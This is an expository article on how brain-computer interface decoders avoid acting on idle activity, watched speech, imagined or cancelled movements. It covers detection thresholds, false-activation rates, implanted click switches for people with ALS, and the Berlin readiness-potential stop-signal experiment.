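# Telling intended commands from passing thoughts in brain-computer interfaces

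## Neural decoders and the kinds of activity they must tell apart

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records a person's brain activity and converts it into the action of a device, such as moving a cursor, speaking a sentence or moving a robot arm. The decoder is the program that does the conversion. A command is brain activity that the user produces to make the device act. Most research aims to help people with paralysis, which can result from a stroke, a spinal cord injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

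A speech BCI should do nothing when its user doesn't intend a command, even though the electrodes are still recording and the decoder is still running. Suppose a paralysed man finishes a conversation through the device and turns to the television. Watching people on the screen talk and reach for things activates some of the same brain areas that supply his commands. He also comments silently on the plot, and at one point he is about to answer his wife but decides not to.

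*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS whose speech decoder ran continuously in the background at home while he used the system for up to 19 hours at a stretch. The decoder mostly worked well, but according to the review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), false detections occasionally produced nonsensical text while he was nominally asleep.

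### From electrode to action

There are three common ways to record the signal. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* explains that each electrode picks up the average activity of many neurons, weakened by the skull and scalp, which limits how precise and fast control can be. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses a grid of electrodes inside the skull, usually on the brain's surface. It still measures groups of neurons, but from much closer. Intracortical electrodes penetrate the brain tissue and can register spikes, the electrical impulses of individual neurons. However, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that EEG is cheap and needs no surgery, so studies can include thousands of people, while intracortical implants remain limited to patients in clinical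 trials.

The later steps are much the same for every sensor. Software cuts the continuous signal into windows, from hundredths of a second to a few seconds long. It then computes features, numbers that summarise the signal in each window. A classifier, a statistical model fitted to earlier recordings, turns the features into a score for each possible command. If a score passes a threshold, the device acts.

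Leeb, Friedman and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Paced (Asynchronous) BCI Control of a Wheelchair in Virtual Environments*, used a version simple enough to follow by hand. A man with a spinal cord injury moved along a virtual street by imagining movements of his paralysed feet, which in his case produced bursts of rhythmic activity at about 17 cycles per second. The software took one EEG channel from above the brain's foot area, kept the frequencies between 15 and 19 cycles per second, squared the signal, averaged it over the past second and took the logarithm. The result was a single feature. To set the threshold, the researchers recorded about two minutes in which he imagined no foot movement, and calculated

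*T* = *m* + 3*s*

where *m* is the mean of the feature in that recording and *s* its standard deviation. Whenever the feature rose above *T*, he moved forward. Otherwise he stood still.

The home implant of Card and colleagues follows the same sequence of steps on a larger scale. It records two features from each of its 256 electrodes, a spike count and the signal's power in the spikes' frequency range, in 20-millisecond bins. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network computes probabilities for the speech sounds of English and for silence, and language models assemble the sounds into words.

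### Commands and everything else

The idle state, or "no-control state" in the technical literature, is any period in which the user does not mean to operate the device. Despite its name, it includes mental activity such as daydreaming and "thinking about a problem or lunch" (Bashashati, Ward and Birch, 2007, *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface*). Besides commands, a decoder may pick up ordinary idle activity (resting, watching, listening), private thoughts and imagined actions, and actions that the user prepares and then cancels. Each of these can resemble a command for a different reason.

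A decoder can mistake watching and listening to someone speak for the patient's own speech because the sensorimotor cortex, which governs movement and bodily sensation, also responds to other people's speech. The experiment closest to the television scene is in *Don't put words in my mouth* (Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues, 2025). Five epilepsy patients with ECoG grids spoke a series of syllables, and the researchers trained a decoder to tell these syllables from rest. They then ran it on recordings made while the same patients silently watched and heard a woman pronounce the syllables on video. On average, the decoder classified 36.57% of the watched syllables as the patient's own speech, though this ranged from 4% to 93% between patients. It made the same error on 0.72% of rest periods in the speaking task.

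Perception explains only part of that gap. The decoder also misread 23% of the pauses between the videos, which suggests that the signal had drifted between recordings. When Schippers and colleagues rescaled each recording to its own rest periods, the error fell to 21% for watched syllables and 7.5% for pauses. Perception still had a clear effect, but the study tested people who could speak and used isolated syllables instead of sentences.

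Imagined action overlaps with commands more directly. In *Watch, Imagine, Attempt*, Vargas-Irwin, Feldman and colleagues (2018) showed two people with paralysed limbs an animated arm reaching for one of four targets, and asked them in separate blocks to watch the movement, imagine making it, or attempt it. About a quarter of the recorded motor cortex neurons distinguished between the reaches during watching, about a quarter during imagining and a third during attempts, and many did so in more than one condition. However, a classifier using the whole population of neurons identified which instruction the person was following in 94% of trials for one participant and 61% for the other, where chance was 33%. The higher figure needs some caution because that participant's classifier also worked in the gaps between animations, so it may partly have detected a frame of mind that lasted for the whole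 block.

Newer recordings suggest a smaller overlap between intending an action and only watching one. In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) found 220 responsive units (single neurons or small clusters) in one participant's motor cortex when the person intended a hand action, and 50 when the person watched one. In a second participant, the counts were 215 and 40 at one implant and 172 and 39 at another. Silent words may be harder to exclude, because *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports a shared neural code for attempted, inner and perceived speech.

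A cancelled action is hard for a decoder to handle because it may begin with genuine preparation to act. Edelman and colleagues describe the readiness potential, a slow change in EEG voltage that accompanies the planning of a voluntary movement. Speech has a planning stage too. Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, studied a paralysed woman with an ECoG implant and found electrodes that carried information about the coming word before the signal to start speaking. A decoder that uses such early activity responds sooner, but it may act on something the user is about to abandon.

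### Cued and self-paced control

Many laboratory systems do not have to make these distinctions. In cued (synchronous) control, a signal tells the user when to act, and the software analyses a fixed stretch of data around it. Because the timing is known, the software only has to work out which command the user intends. In self-paced (asynchronous) control, the user can act at any moment, and the decoder has to find the commands in a continuous stream of data. *Toward a Semi-Self-Paced EEG Brain Computer Interface*, a paper on a design between the two, objects that cued control sidesteps the question of whether the user is making a choice at all.

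A decoder trained only on cued trials cannot simply move from the first setting to the second. Suppose its training data contain imagined left-hand and right-hand movements and nothing else. For each window it computes two scores, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and typically converts them into probabilities by the softmax formula:

*p*₁ = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂))

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the decoder cannot assign any probability to "neither". If brain activity recorded while the user watches television happens to produce scores of 2 and −1, the decoder outputs "left" with 95% probability. The formula only compares left with right, and a window can look much more like left than right without looking much like either. This is why cued spelling systems give random output when the user takes a break to think, as *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control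 state detection* notes.

A classifier's confidence can be a poor guide to whether brain activity is of a kind it was trained on. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces*, took classifiers trained on left-hand and right-hand imagery and gave them imagined foot or tongue movements. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen window of the unfamiliar imagery would be rated more anomalous than a randomly chosen window of hand imagery, where 0.5 is chance level. The classifier's own confidence scored 0.50 on one dataset and 0.56 on another. A method that also considered how far a window lay from the training examples, and how abruptly the features changed from one window to the next, reached 0.70 and 0.86. These tests used old recordings, and deliberately imagined movements are more orderly than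 passing thoughts, so the results may not carry over to passing thoughts during live use.

The usual remedy is to put a gate in front of the classifier. Wu, Li and Wu (2024), in *Motor Imagery Classification for Asynchronous EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, first estimate the probability that a window contains any imagery, and pass it on only if that probability exceeds a threshold. Their accuracy score covers only the periods of real imagery, so an activation during rest does not lower it. Liu and colleagues report that their gate was right about 80% of the time, which at eight windows a second means more than one error every second. *An Algorithm for Idle-State Detection in Motor-Imagery-Based Brain-Computer Interface* raises a more basic problem, which is that the idle state covers so many activities that nobody can collect a representative sample of it for training.

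Silva and colleagues therefore designed their system to ignore particular distractions, working with two paralysed people and a ten-word vocabulary. Their detector has separate classes for silence, preparation, speech, reading and listening, although the researchers left out the reading examples for one user. The speech probability must stay above a threshold for half a second. A second model then examines about four seconds of data to verify that the event is attempted speech, meaning a real effort to speak, before a third model chooses the word. In 63 minutes of reading and listening, neither activity set off the system, although a laugh once did. In offline tests without the verification model, and with a detector trained on speech alone, false activations occurred as often as every 27 seconds for one user and every three minutes for the other.

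This is the best evidence that a decoder can ignore the television, but the test lasted only 63 minutes. With no events in that time, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is still almost three an hour, which would be noticeable over a 19-hour day.

### False activations, missed commands and the threshold

A decoder of this kind can produce a false activation, in which the device acts when the user gave no command, or a missed command, in which the device does not respond to a command. Because the scores for commands and idle activity overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors. Raising the threshold prevents some false activations but causes more missed commands.

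Bashashati and colleagues tested a detector that looked for hand movements in the EEG of four able-bodied volunteers and made a decision every sixteenth of a second. When they set the threshold so that 1% of idle decisions were wrong, it detected 54% of the movements. When they allowed more than 3% to be wrong, it detected almost all of them. But a 1% error rate produces a false activation about every six seconds, which the researchers considered unsuitable for real use, and a 3% rate produces one about every two seconds.

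The scoring also accounts for part of the high detection rate. A movement counted as detected if the device activated at least once in the 0.75 seconds around it, a period containing twelve decisions. If these decisions were independent, a 3% error rate would produce at least one chance activation in 31% of such periods. Neighbouring decisions are not independent, so the real share is probably lower.

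The best threshold depends on how much each kind of error affects the user. Silva and colleagues asked their two participants whether they would accept a delay of one or two seconds for fewer false activations. One wanted this in every setting. The other wanted it for formal occasions such as a work presentation, but strongly preferred a fast system with some false activations for informal talk.

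Even counting the errors is hard, because it requires knowing what the user meant. Leeb and colleagues explain that control is no longer self-paced if the experimenter tells the user when to act, and that asking the user to report each error by speaking or pressing a key changes the EEG. They instead used a task that users could complete only by both moving and stopping at will, but it did not provide a rate of false activations.

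### Why a small error rate can swamp the commands

Commands are rare compared with the decisions a decoder makes. Suppose a decoder examines ten windows a second, or 36,000 an hour, and wrongly activates the device in 0.1% of them, which is about 36 false activations an hour. That error rate is close to what the three-standard-deviation threshold of Leeb and colleagues would allow if idle activity followed a bell curve. If the user gives 20 commands in that hour and the decoder detects 19 of them (95%), the device acts about 55 times, and the user intended only about 35% of those actions.

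In general, the share of actions that the user meant is

*ch* / (*ch* + *nf*)

where *c* is the number of commands an hour, *h* the proportion detected, *n* the number of idle windows an hour and *f* the error rate per window. (The example treats all 36,000 windows as idle, which makes little difference.) Perfect detection would raise the share only from 35% to 36%. For nine actions in ten to be intended, the error rate would have to fall to about one window in 17,000.

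The share of actions that are intended also depends on how often the user gives commands. In Bashashati and colleagues' experiment, a cue came about every 6.7 seconds, or about 537 times an hour. At that pace, the same hypothetical decoder would detect 510 commands and produce at most 36 false activations, so 93% of its actions would be intended. A laboratory test with frequent cues can therefore make a decoder look dependable when it would be a nuisance to someone who gives few commands, such as a person watching television for an evening.

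Published false positive rates also need care, because papers define them differently. Bashashati and colleagues divide false activations by all idle decisions, while Silva and colleagues divide them by all detected events. The imaginary decoder has a false positive rate of 0.1% by the first definition and 65% by the second.

The figure of 36 is a rough guide because overlapping windows are correlated. Liu and colleagues use two-second windows and start a new one every eighth of a second, so each shares 94% of its data with the one before. A stray burst of activity will usually push several windows in a row over the threshold. If the device treats each run of windows as a single command, 36 wrong windows might amount to four or five separate incidents. Errors also cluster over longer periods, since an hour of lively conversation on television differs from an hour of sleep, so an average of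 36 could include an afternoon with few errors and an evening with many.

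## Brain-operated switches and the problem of the idle user

A switch is the simplest device a person can operate with brain signals. It has only one command, so the decoder doesn't have to choose between commands, but it still has to recognise when the user isn't giving the command.

Most early systems used cued control, so this problem didn't arise. Mason and Birch (2000), in *A Brain-Controlled Switch for Asynchronous Control Applications*, turned to tasks such as monitoring and adjusting a process, where the user pays attention throughout but gives commands only occasionally, at moments the system can't predict. They called the time between commands "attentive idleness" and ran the first extensive test of a switch that had to stay off during it.

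### The first switch

The switch responded to a quick bend of the right index finger. Voluntary movement comes with a slow wave in the EEG, at 1 to 4 cycles per second, over the brain's motor areas. A classifier that used only the power in this frequency range did no better than chance, so Mason and Birch used the shape of the wave. For each of six pairs of electrodes, the software measured how far the voltage rose or fell between set moments. It multiplied two of these differences, or recorded zero if either had the wrong sign. Their classifier compared the resulting six numbers with stored examples of movement and of idling, and picked the closest match. It did this sixteen times a second, and averaging five successive results made it more accurate.

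Five men tested the switch by moving their fingers rather than imagining the movements. A sensor glove recorded the time of each movement, whereas people can't report exactly when they imagined one. Mason and Birch assumed that imagined movements would look similar enough in the EEG for the switch to work with them too. The men watched two balls moving around a screen. In idle trials they kept still and watched for collisions. In the other trials they waited at least three seconds and then moved when they chose. The researchers collected 50 trials of each kind per man and ran the switch on the recordings afterwards.

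Depending on the man and the threshold, the switch detected 38% to 81% of movements and was wrong in 0.3% to 11.6% of its decisions during idle trials. These figures exclude one man, a classical guitarist, whose signal was the weakest. For the man with the best results, changing the threshold to detect 81% of movements instead of 60% raised the error rate during idle trials from 1.6% to 6%. The switch made sixteen decisions a second, so even the 1.6% rate meant a wrong decision about every four seconds.

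Most of the errors, though, fell in fewer than 30% of each man's idle trials, so the switch could stay off through whole trials. The hit rates may also be too low, because a movement counted as detected only if the decision at that exact moment was right. Borisoff, Mason and Birch (2006), in *Brain interface research for asynchronous control applications*, later reported average hit rates of 73% with 2% false positives for the switches their organisation had developed.

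### Two implanted click devices

Electrodes inside the skull gave later switches a clearer signal. In 2015 a team in Utrecht implanted electrodes over the motor cortex of a woman with late-stage ALS and placed a transmitter under the skin of her chest. To click, she attempted to move her right hand, which changed the power of the signal in a low and a high frequency band. She spelled by switch scanning, in which the computer highlights groups of letters in turn and the user clicks when the right one lights up. *Fully Implanted Brain-Computer Interface in a Locked-In Patient with ALS* (2016) reports that she could type independently 28 weeks after the operation, at about two letters a minute.

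In the Utrecht team's system, her signal had to stay past a threshold for five successive 200-millisecond measurements to produce a click, so each click took at least a second (Candrea, Shah and colleagues, 2024, *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface*). The system was right 87% to 91% of the time, counting both correct clicks and correctly withheld ones. The team needed several months of recordings to tune it.

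She used the implant at home for almost seven years. Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues (2024) report in *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* that it was available to her 20 to 24 hours a day for 11 months from September 2020, mainly so that she could call a caregiver. For more than three years she had no other way to get anyone's attention.

Even so, nobody knows how often the implant clicked by mistake in the daytime. At her request, to protect her privacy, the home logs did not record what she wrote or whether the clicks were correct. To check whether she had meant to call them, her caregivers had to ask her, and she answered with a small movement at the corner of her mouth. As ALS made that movement harder to read, they became unsure whether her calls were intended.

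Candrea and colleagues could count false clicks because their participant, a 61-year-old man with ALS, could still partly close his fingers, and a camera filmed his hand. He clicked by attempting a grasp. Two grids with 128 electrodes in total measured the signal's power between 110 and 170 cycles per second, where activity rises and falls quickly with movement. Every tenth of a second, a neural network classified the latest second of data as "rest" or "grasp". A click counted as false if it did not appear within 1.5 seconds of the start of a grasp.

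The researchers trained this detector on 44 minutes of data and then left it unchanged. The man used it in the laboratory for 626 minutes over 90 days, almost entirely for spelling. At a strict setting, it detected 94.9% of his grasps and produced 1.7 false clicks an hour. At a looser setting, it detected 97.8% and produced 6 false clicks an hour.

These are medians across sessions, which are lower than the averages because some sessions were much worse than others. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 2 to 14 false clicks an hour at the strict setting and from 5 to 18 at the looser one. The man was making about eleven intended clicks a minute, so nearly all the clicks were intended. If he gave only a few commands an hour, the share of intended clicks would be far lower, for the base-rate reason explained earlier. Candrea and colleagues do not report a false-click rate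 for time he spent doing something other than using the device.

### Rest classes, required durations and lock-outs

Candrea and colleagues kept false clicks down with a rest class, a required duration and a lock-out period.

A rest class lets a decoder output "no command", which the decoder described earlier, trained only on left and right, could not do. To create one, the researchers asked the man to attempt a grasp whenever a cue flashed, and otherwise to keep still and look at a cross. They labelled about 0.8 seconds of brain activity after each cue as "grasp" and everything else as "rest".

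The researchers had far more examples of rest than of grasping, so they discarded rest examples at random until the two classes were the same size. Otherwise the network could have scored well by choosing "rest" nearly every time. But training on balanced data also makes the network overestimate how likely a command is in real life. If such a network gives a 90% probability of a grasp, but grasps fill only 1% of the user's time, the correct probability is about 8%.

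When Candrea and colleagues simulated retraining the detector on additional data from the man's earlier spelling sessions, it detected slightly more grasps (99% instead of 97%), but false clicks rose from 9 to 38 an hour.

Dwell is the time a signal must last before the device acts. The detector kept the network's seven latest outputs, and at first all seven had to be "grasp" to produce a click. The man later said he would prefer a more sensitive switch even if it made more mistakes, so the researchers changed the rule to any four out of seven. This cut the typical delay between the start of a grasp and the click on the screen from 0.93 to 0.68 seconds.

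If the network's errors were independent, requiring at least four "grasp" outputs out of seven, instead of all seven, would have caused far more false clicks. Suppose the network wrongly outputs "grasp" in one idle window out of ten. The probability of seven wrong outputs in a row would be 0.1⁷, or one in ten million, while at least four out of seven would be wrong about once in 370 times. The looser rule would therefore allow about 27,000 times as many false clicks. In the actual sessions, the median false-click rate was only about 3.5 times as high, and the difference was not statistically significant.

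The likely reason is that consecutive outputs come from overlapping windows that share about nine-tenths of their data, so errors come in runs. A dwell therefore removes brief glitches but does little to filter out longer activity that resembles a grasp.

After the device acts on a command, it ignores the signal for a set time, called the lock-out period. Candrea and colleagues set this to one second so that a single grasp could not produce two clicks. A lock-out can't prevent the first false click, but it limits how many can follow. Five seconds of misleading activity could set off dozens of clicks without the lock-out, but only about five with it. The user, however, has to wait before giving another command. In their study, typing a letter took two clicks, one for the row and one for the column, so the spelling program started each row with an empty column to give the participant time to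 prepare.

### Turning the whole system on and off

These safeguards work while the user is operating the device, but eventually the user will want to turn it off and back on. Mason and Birch treated this as a separate and harder problem. A system waiting for an "on" signal has to distinguish that signal from every other brain state, while a switch in use only has to distinguish commands from attentive idleness. They noted that a user could in theory turn the system on before each command and off after it, but this would be slow and tiring.

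The Utrecht team also had to prevent unintended clicks at night. In *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues (2026) ran the woman's daytime decoder on 86 hours of recordings from 17 nights when she was not using the implant. It produced 245 clicks an hour, or about one every 15 seconds. In later recordings, the team found that the signal was stronger and more variable at night than during the day, which may explain why the daytime settings produced so many unintended clicks.

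The implant also had a second command with a much longer dwell. If she kept up the attempted movement for more than 7.6 seconds, the system opened a window for calling a caregiver or woke from standby. On the same recordings, this command went off 13 times an hour, which is 95% less often than the ordinary click but would still have interrupted the night about every five minutes.

The team therefore designed a night mode with its own "on" signal. Medical tape kept the woman's eyes closed at night, so she followed the rhythm of her ventilator instead of cues on a screen. She attempted to move her hand during one four-second breathing cycle, rested during the next, and repeated the pattern. Each time she stopped, the power in the low frequency band rose sharply. If it stayed above a threshold for two seconds, the software counted one event, and the next event had to follow six to ten seconds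 later. After 12 events (later reduced to 11), the system switched on and she could call a caregiver. The sequence took about a minute and a half.

Brain activity at night may often resemble one attempted movement, but it is much less likely to resemble eleven in a row at the right intervals. A mental password for a speech implant relies on the same idea.

The night mode made no false calls on the 17 recorded nights, but the team had used those nights to design it, so it still had to be tested in live use. Over 337 nights, caregivers asked the woman after each call whether she had meant it, and each morning whether she had tried to call without success. False calls occurred on 8% of nights and missed calls on 15%. The averages in Leinders and colleagues' report imply roughly 450 successful calls, 120 missed ones and 30 false ones. About 94% of the calls the system made were intended, but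 it missed around one attempt in five.

The team once reduced the number of events from 11 to 10 to make calling easier. The system made two false calls the next night, and the team went back to 11 because the woman preferred missed calls to false ones. The man in the spelling study had made the opposite choice, but he only had to correct his mistakes, whereas a false call woke both the woman and a caregiver. *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces* points out that false activations matter even more when the user is in physical contact with the device, as with a powered brace, than when the device only moves a cursor.

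### Two-stage gating and unfamiliar activity

A wheelchair or a cursor needs more than one command. Mason and Birch suggested putting their switch in front of a decoder designed for cued use, so that the user could start a period of control whenever they wanted. Two-stage gating does something similar without a separate action by the user. The first stage detects whether the user is imagining any movement, and the second identifies which movement it is.

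Wu and colleagues trained their first stage on equal numbers of recordings from imagery and from adjacent rest periods. They also created artificial examples of transitions between imagery and rest by averaging one recording of each kind, and trained the network to represent these differently from the real recordings. Once the gate opened, the second stage steadied its output by averaging its probabilities over all the windows since the opening.

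Wu and colleagues tested the method on recordings from four public datasets, two of which contain the same people. The gate identified imagery with 93% accuracy when the training and test data came from the same person, and 91% when they came from different people. The whole system named the correct movement in 68% and 65% of cases, respectively. When they supplied the timing of each movement, the second stage reached 74% for the same person, so having to find the movement lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. All these results exclude several people whose scores were close to chance.

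The gate scored best when it opened at a probability of only 0.2, probably because the scoring ignores activations during rest. A threshold chosen this way could cause many false activations at home.

Liu and colleagues argue that even a gate that separates rest from task well isn't enough. A user who talks silently to herself, shifts her attention or imagines a movement outside the set of commands is not at rest, so the gate may let this activity through. An ordinary second stage must then label it as one of the commands. They don't think it should count as rest either, since it may look more like a command than like rest. Their system therefore takes no action during rest, gives a command for familiar imagery and rejects unfamiliar activity.

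Their score for unfamiliarity adds three measures, after putting them on a common scale:

*S* = *E* + *D* + *C*

*E* is high when the classifier's scores for all the commands are low. *D* measures how far the features of the current window lie from the training examples. *C* measures how abruptly the features are changing:

*C* = ‖*f*ₜ − 2*f*ₜ₋₁ + *f*ₜ₋₂‖

where *f*ₜ is the list of features for the current window and the other two terms come from the windows before it. If the features stay constant or change at a steady rate, *C* is zero. The reasoning is that once a user settles into a familiar imagined movement, the features should change smoothly, whereas unfamiliar activity may jump about. The system rejects any window for which *S* exceeds a threshold.

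Liu and colleagues tested the score on recordings of 13 people, with the foot and tongue imagery described earlier as the unfamiliar activity. *E* alone averaged 0.52 (chance is 0.5), *D* alone 0.75, *C* alone 0.73 and the full score 0.78. Individual results ranged from 0.51 to 0.94. These figures do not measure false commands per hour, which would depend on the threshold and on how often the user's mind wanders.

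Rejection also has a limit that better scores would not remove. Suppose that imagining a left-hand movement steers a wheelchair to the left, and the user happens to remember catching a ball with her left hand. Her brain activity may closely match the training examples for "left", in which case the system can't reject it as unfamiliar, even though she didn't mean it as a command.

### Rest in the laboratory and idle time at home

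A decoder learns to recognize rest from its training data, and most laboratories record rest in much the same way. Between cues, Candrea and colleagues' participant looked at a cross, and each session began with a minute of sitting still and quiet for calibration. In the study by Schippers and colleagues, patients looked at a cross for 2.5 seconds at a time. Wu and colleagues took their rest data from the gaps around imagined movements. In all these cases the person is awake and keeping still, and usually expects another task within seconds. These recordings don't cover much of what the same person does at home, such as eating, arguing, being washed and falling asleep.

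Mason and Birch found early evidence that false positives depend on what users do while idle. An older detector had produced 3% false positives in its original test. On Mason and Birch's recordings, it detected a similar share of movements, about 67%, but produced 30% false positives. Part of the increase may have come from the finger movement they chose, which produces a weaker signal, and from the original test making only one decision per idle trial. But the people in the original test had also not been paying attention during idle periods, whereas the men watching the balls had. The older detector may have partly been detecting attention, in which case it would produce false positives whenever an idle user concentrated on something else.

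A laboratory can add more kinds of idle activity to the training data. Schippers and colleagues found that a classifier with a separate class for hearing and watching speech could reliably distinguish this activity from the patient's own speech and from rest. This works only for activities researchers have thought of and recorded. For the Utrecht implant, for example, handling sleep required separate recordings and a separate design.

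Even a varied experiment is a poor guide to how often false detections would occur at home. *Grasp Detection from Human ECoG during Natural Reach-to-Grasp Movements* describes a detector tested on three people who reached in different directions, grasped in two ways and carried cups of different weights. Most of its false detections were real grasps that it detected slightly too early or too late. But the paper cautions that such a test can't show how many false detections everyday activities would cause, because that would require recording movement and brain activity over a much broader range of behaviour.

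Such recordings would also need a way to establish what the user meant. In a laboratory, a camera can show this if the person can still move, but many of the people who most need these devices can't move. The night-mode figures exist only because caregivers asked the woman about her calls, and they stopped keeping the log once they could no longer understand her answers.

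## Movements prepared and then cancelled: the Berlin stop-signal experiment

The risk that a decoder acts on a movement the user is about to cancel depends on how early the decoder responds and how late the user can still cancel.

### The readiness potential and Libet's veto

The EEG over the motor areas of the brain starts to change before a person makes a spontaneous movement. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported this in 1965, after averaging recordings of 512 hand movements. The voltage drifted slowly in the negative direction, starting 1 to 1.5 seconds before the hand moved, and this drift is called the readiness potential. Lavazza (2016), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, puts its size at a few microvolts, which makes it hard to see in a single recording.

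In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet compared the timing of the readiness potential with people's sense of when they decided to move. He asked them to bend a wrist whenever they liked while watching a clock, and to report where the clock's hand had been when they first felt the intention to move. The readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the reported intention came about 200 milliseconds before it. The brain had apparently been preparing for about 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of deciding to move.

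Libet thought that people could still stop the movement in the remaining time, and called this a veto. Reimer writes in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?* that Libet first thought the will starts actions and later thought it blocks them. Critics objected that he treated the veto as if no brain process produced it. Lavazza adds that brain activity also precedes decisions to hold back.

Libet's evidence for the veto came from people who cancelled a movement they had planned for a set time. The veto is harder to test on spontaneous movements, because the experimenter has to interrupt the person after the readiness potential has begun but before the movement starts. Random interruptions rarely fall into that gap.

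### A duel with a computer

A group in Berlin solved this problem with a BCI that detected the readiness potential in real time. *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (Schultze-Kraft, 2016) describes the experiment, which the group designed as a duel between a person and a computer.

Each player sat in front of a screen with the right foot just behind a pedal. When a circle on the screen turned green, the player had to wait two seconds and could then press the pedal at any time. If the circle turned red, the player had to stay still, even if just about to move. Players earned a bonus for pressing without an interruption and for waiting longer. Electrodes on the calf recorded when the muscle became active, on average 316 milliseconds before the pedal went down.

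The researchers recruited 12 healthy people but dropped two after the first stage because their readiness potentials were so weak that the classifier performed close to chance. The other ten completed about 326 rounds each.

In the first stage, the computer turned the circle red at random times. The researchers then trained a classifier for each player to distinguish the 1.2 seconds of EEG before each movement from the 1.2 seconds before each round began, when the player was not about to move. They averaged the signal in 100-millisecond steps, which gave 12 numbers for each of the 8 to 12 electrodes with above-average readiness potentials. From then on, the classifier scored the latest 1.2 seconds of EEG a hundred times a second, and the circle turned red whenever the score crossed that player's threshold.

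During the second stage, the players didn't know that anything had changed. Before the third, the researchers told them that the computer was trying to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable. In 40% of the rounds in these two stages, the computer only noted when it would have turned the circle red, and let the player carry on. The other rounds ended like this:

| Outcome | Stage 1: random red lights | Stage 2: predicted, player unaware | Stage 3: predicted, player informed |
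|---|---|---|---|
| Player pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Red light, but player still pressed | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Red light; player began to move but stopped | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Red light and no movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

The classifier halved the share of rounds in which the player pressed without being interrupted. Telling the players about the classifier hardly changed that share, and the shape of their readiness potentials stayed the same. They might have learned to evade the computer with more practice, since each made only about 100 movements after the warning. When the researchers asked after the second stage what seemed to cause the interruptions, four players mentioned moving the foot, and three mentioned thinking about pressing or feeling the urge to press.

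### The point of no return

How players responded to a red light depended on when it came. When they pressed the pedal anyway, the light had mostly turned red after the calf muscle became active. When they began to move but stopped short of the pedal, it had turned red earlier, from about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. When it turned red earlier still, they hardly ever moved.

Yet in the rounds without a red light, the computer had often detected a coming movement more than 200 milliseconds ahead. It presumably detected movements equally early in rounds with a red light, and the players then cancelled them before any muscle became active. Schultze-Kraft concludes that people can cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun, but only up to a point of no return about 200 milliseconds before the movement starts.

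This conclusion depends on the unclear rounds, in which the light turned red and no movement followed. Some were probably false alarms, in which the player had not been preparing to move. To check whether all of them were, the researchers looked for a second sign of preparation, a drop in the strength of certain EEG rhythms that comes from a different source in the brain. A classifier trained on this drop scored 50.5% on the random red lights of the first stage, where chance was 50%. It scored 58.9% on the unclear rounds and about 65% on rounds in which the player moved. So the players had been preparing to move in at least some of the unclear rounds, but the result doesn't show how many or which ones.

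Nerve signals take only 25 to 30 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the calf, too little to explain a limit of 200 milliseconds. Schultze-Kraft attributes the limit to the time a person needs to see a stop signal and act on it. *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* reports a similar figure, 216 milliseconds, for people who had begun to respond to a cue when they received a stop signal. In about half of the successful stops, their finger muscles had already become slightly active. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* also reports that movements could be stopped after they started, as long as the change in force stayed below a threshold. There is therefore also a later limit, after which a person can't stop the movement.

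If reaction time explains the 200 milliseconds, the figure applies to people who respond to an outside signal. A user who changes their mind unprompted doesn't need time to notice a red light and might be able to cancel closer to the movement. *Simulating the point of no return in human volitional action* (2025), a conference abstract about a computer model of the brain's sensory and motor areas, offers a different explanation. Repeating an action builds circuits whose activity reinforces itself, and once such a circuit ignites, the person can no longer abort the action. That limit would apply whatever the reason for stopping. The Berlin experiment can't show which explanation is right, because all its stop signals came from outside.

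### Early triggering and its cost

Engineers have good reason to want an early signal. Lew, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2012), in *Detection of self-paced reaching movement intention from EEG signals*, detected the intention to reach about 500 milliseconds before the movement in 12 people, two of whom had had strokes. They hope the brain will recover better if a rehabilitation robot assists the arm soon after the plan to move forms.

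*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) reviews simulator experiments in which 18 people followed a car that sometimes braked hard. The researchers estimated that detecting the driver's intention to brake would save about 130 milliseconds, which would shorten the braking distance by 3.66 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. But a driver who has started to brake may realise that it would be better to steer around the obstacle, which is no longer possible if the car brakes at the first sign of preparation.

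The same problem would arise if a user were about to make a robot hand let go of a cup, then saw that the cup wasn't over the table. The timeline below compares a decoder that responds 500 milliseconds before the attempted movement, as in the reaching study, with one that responds 680 milliseconds after it begins, the typical delay of the implanted click device at its faster setting. Time zero is when the attempted movement would begin.

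| Time (milliseconds) | User | Early decoder | Decoder that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | Starts preparing to release the cup | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| −500 | Is still preparing | Opens the hand | Does nothing |
| −400 | Sees that the cup isn't over the table | Cup is already falling | Does nothing |
| −200 | Reaches the point of no return, having cancelled in time | Too late to help | Does nothing |
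| 0 | Makes no attempt to move | Too late to help | Receives no command |
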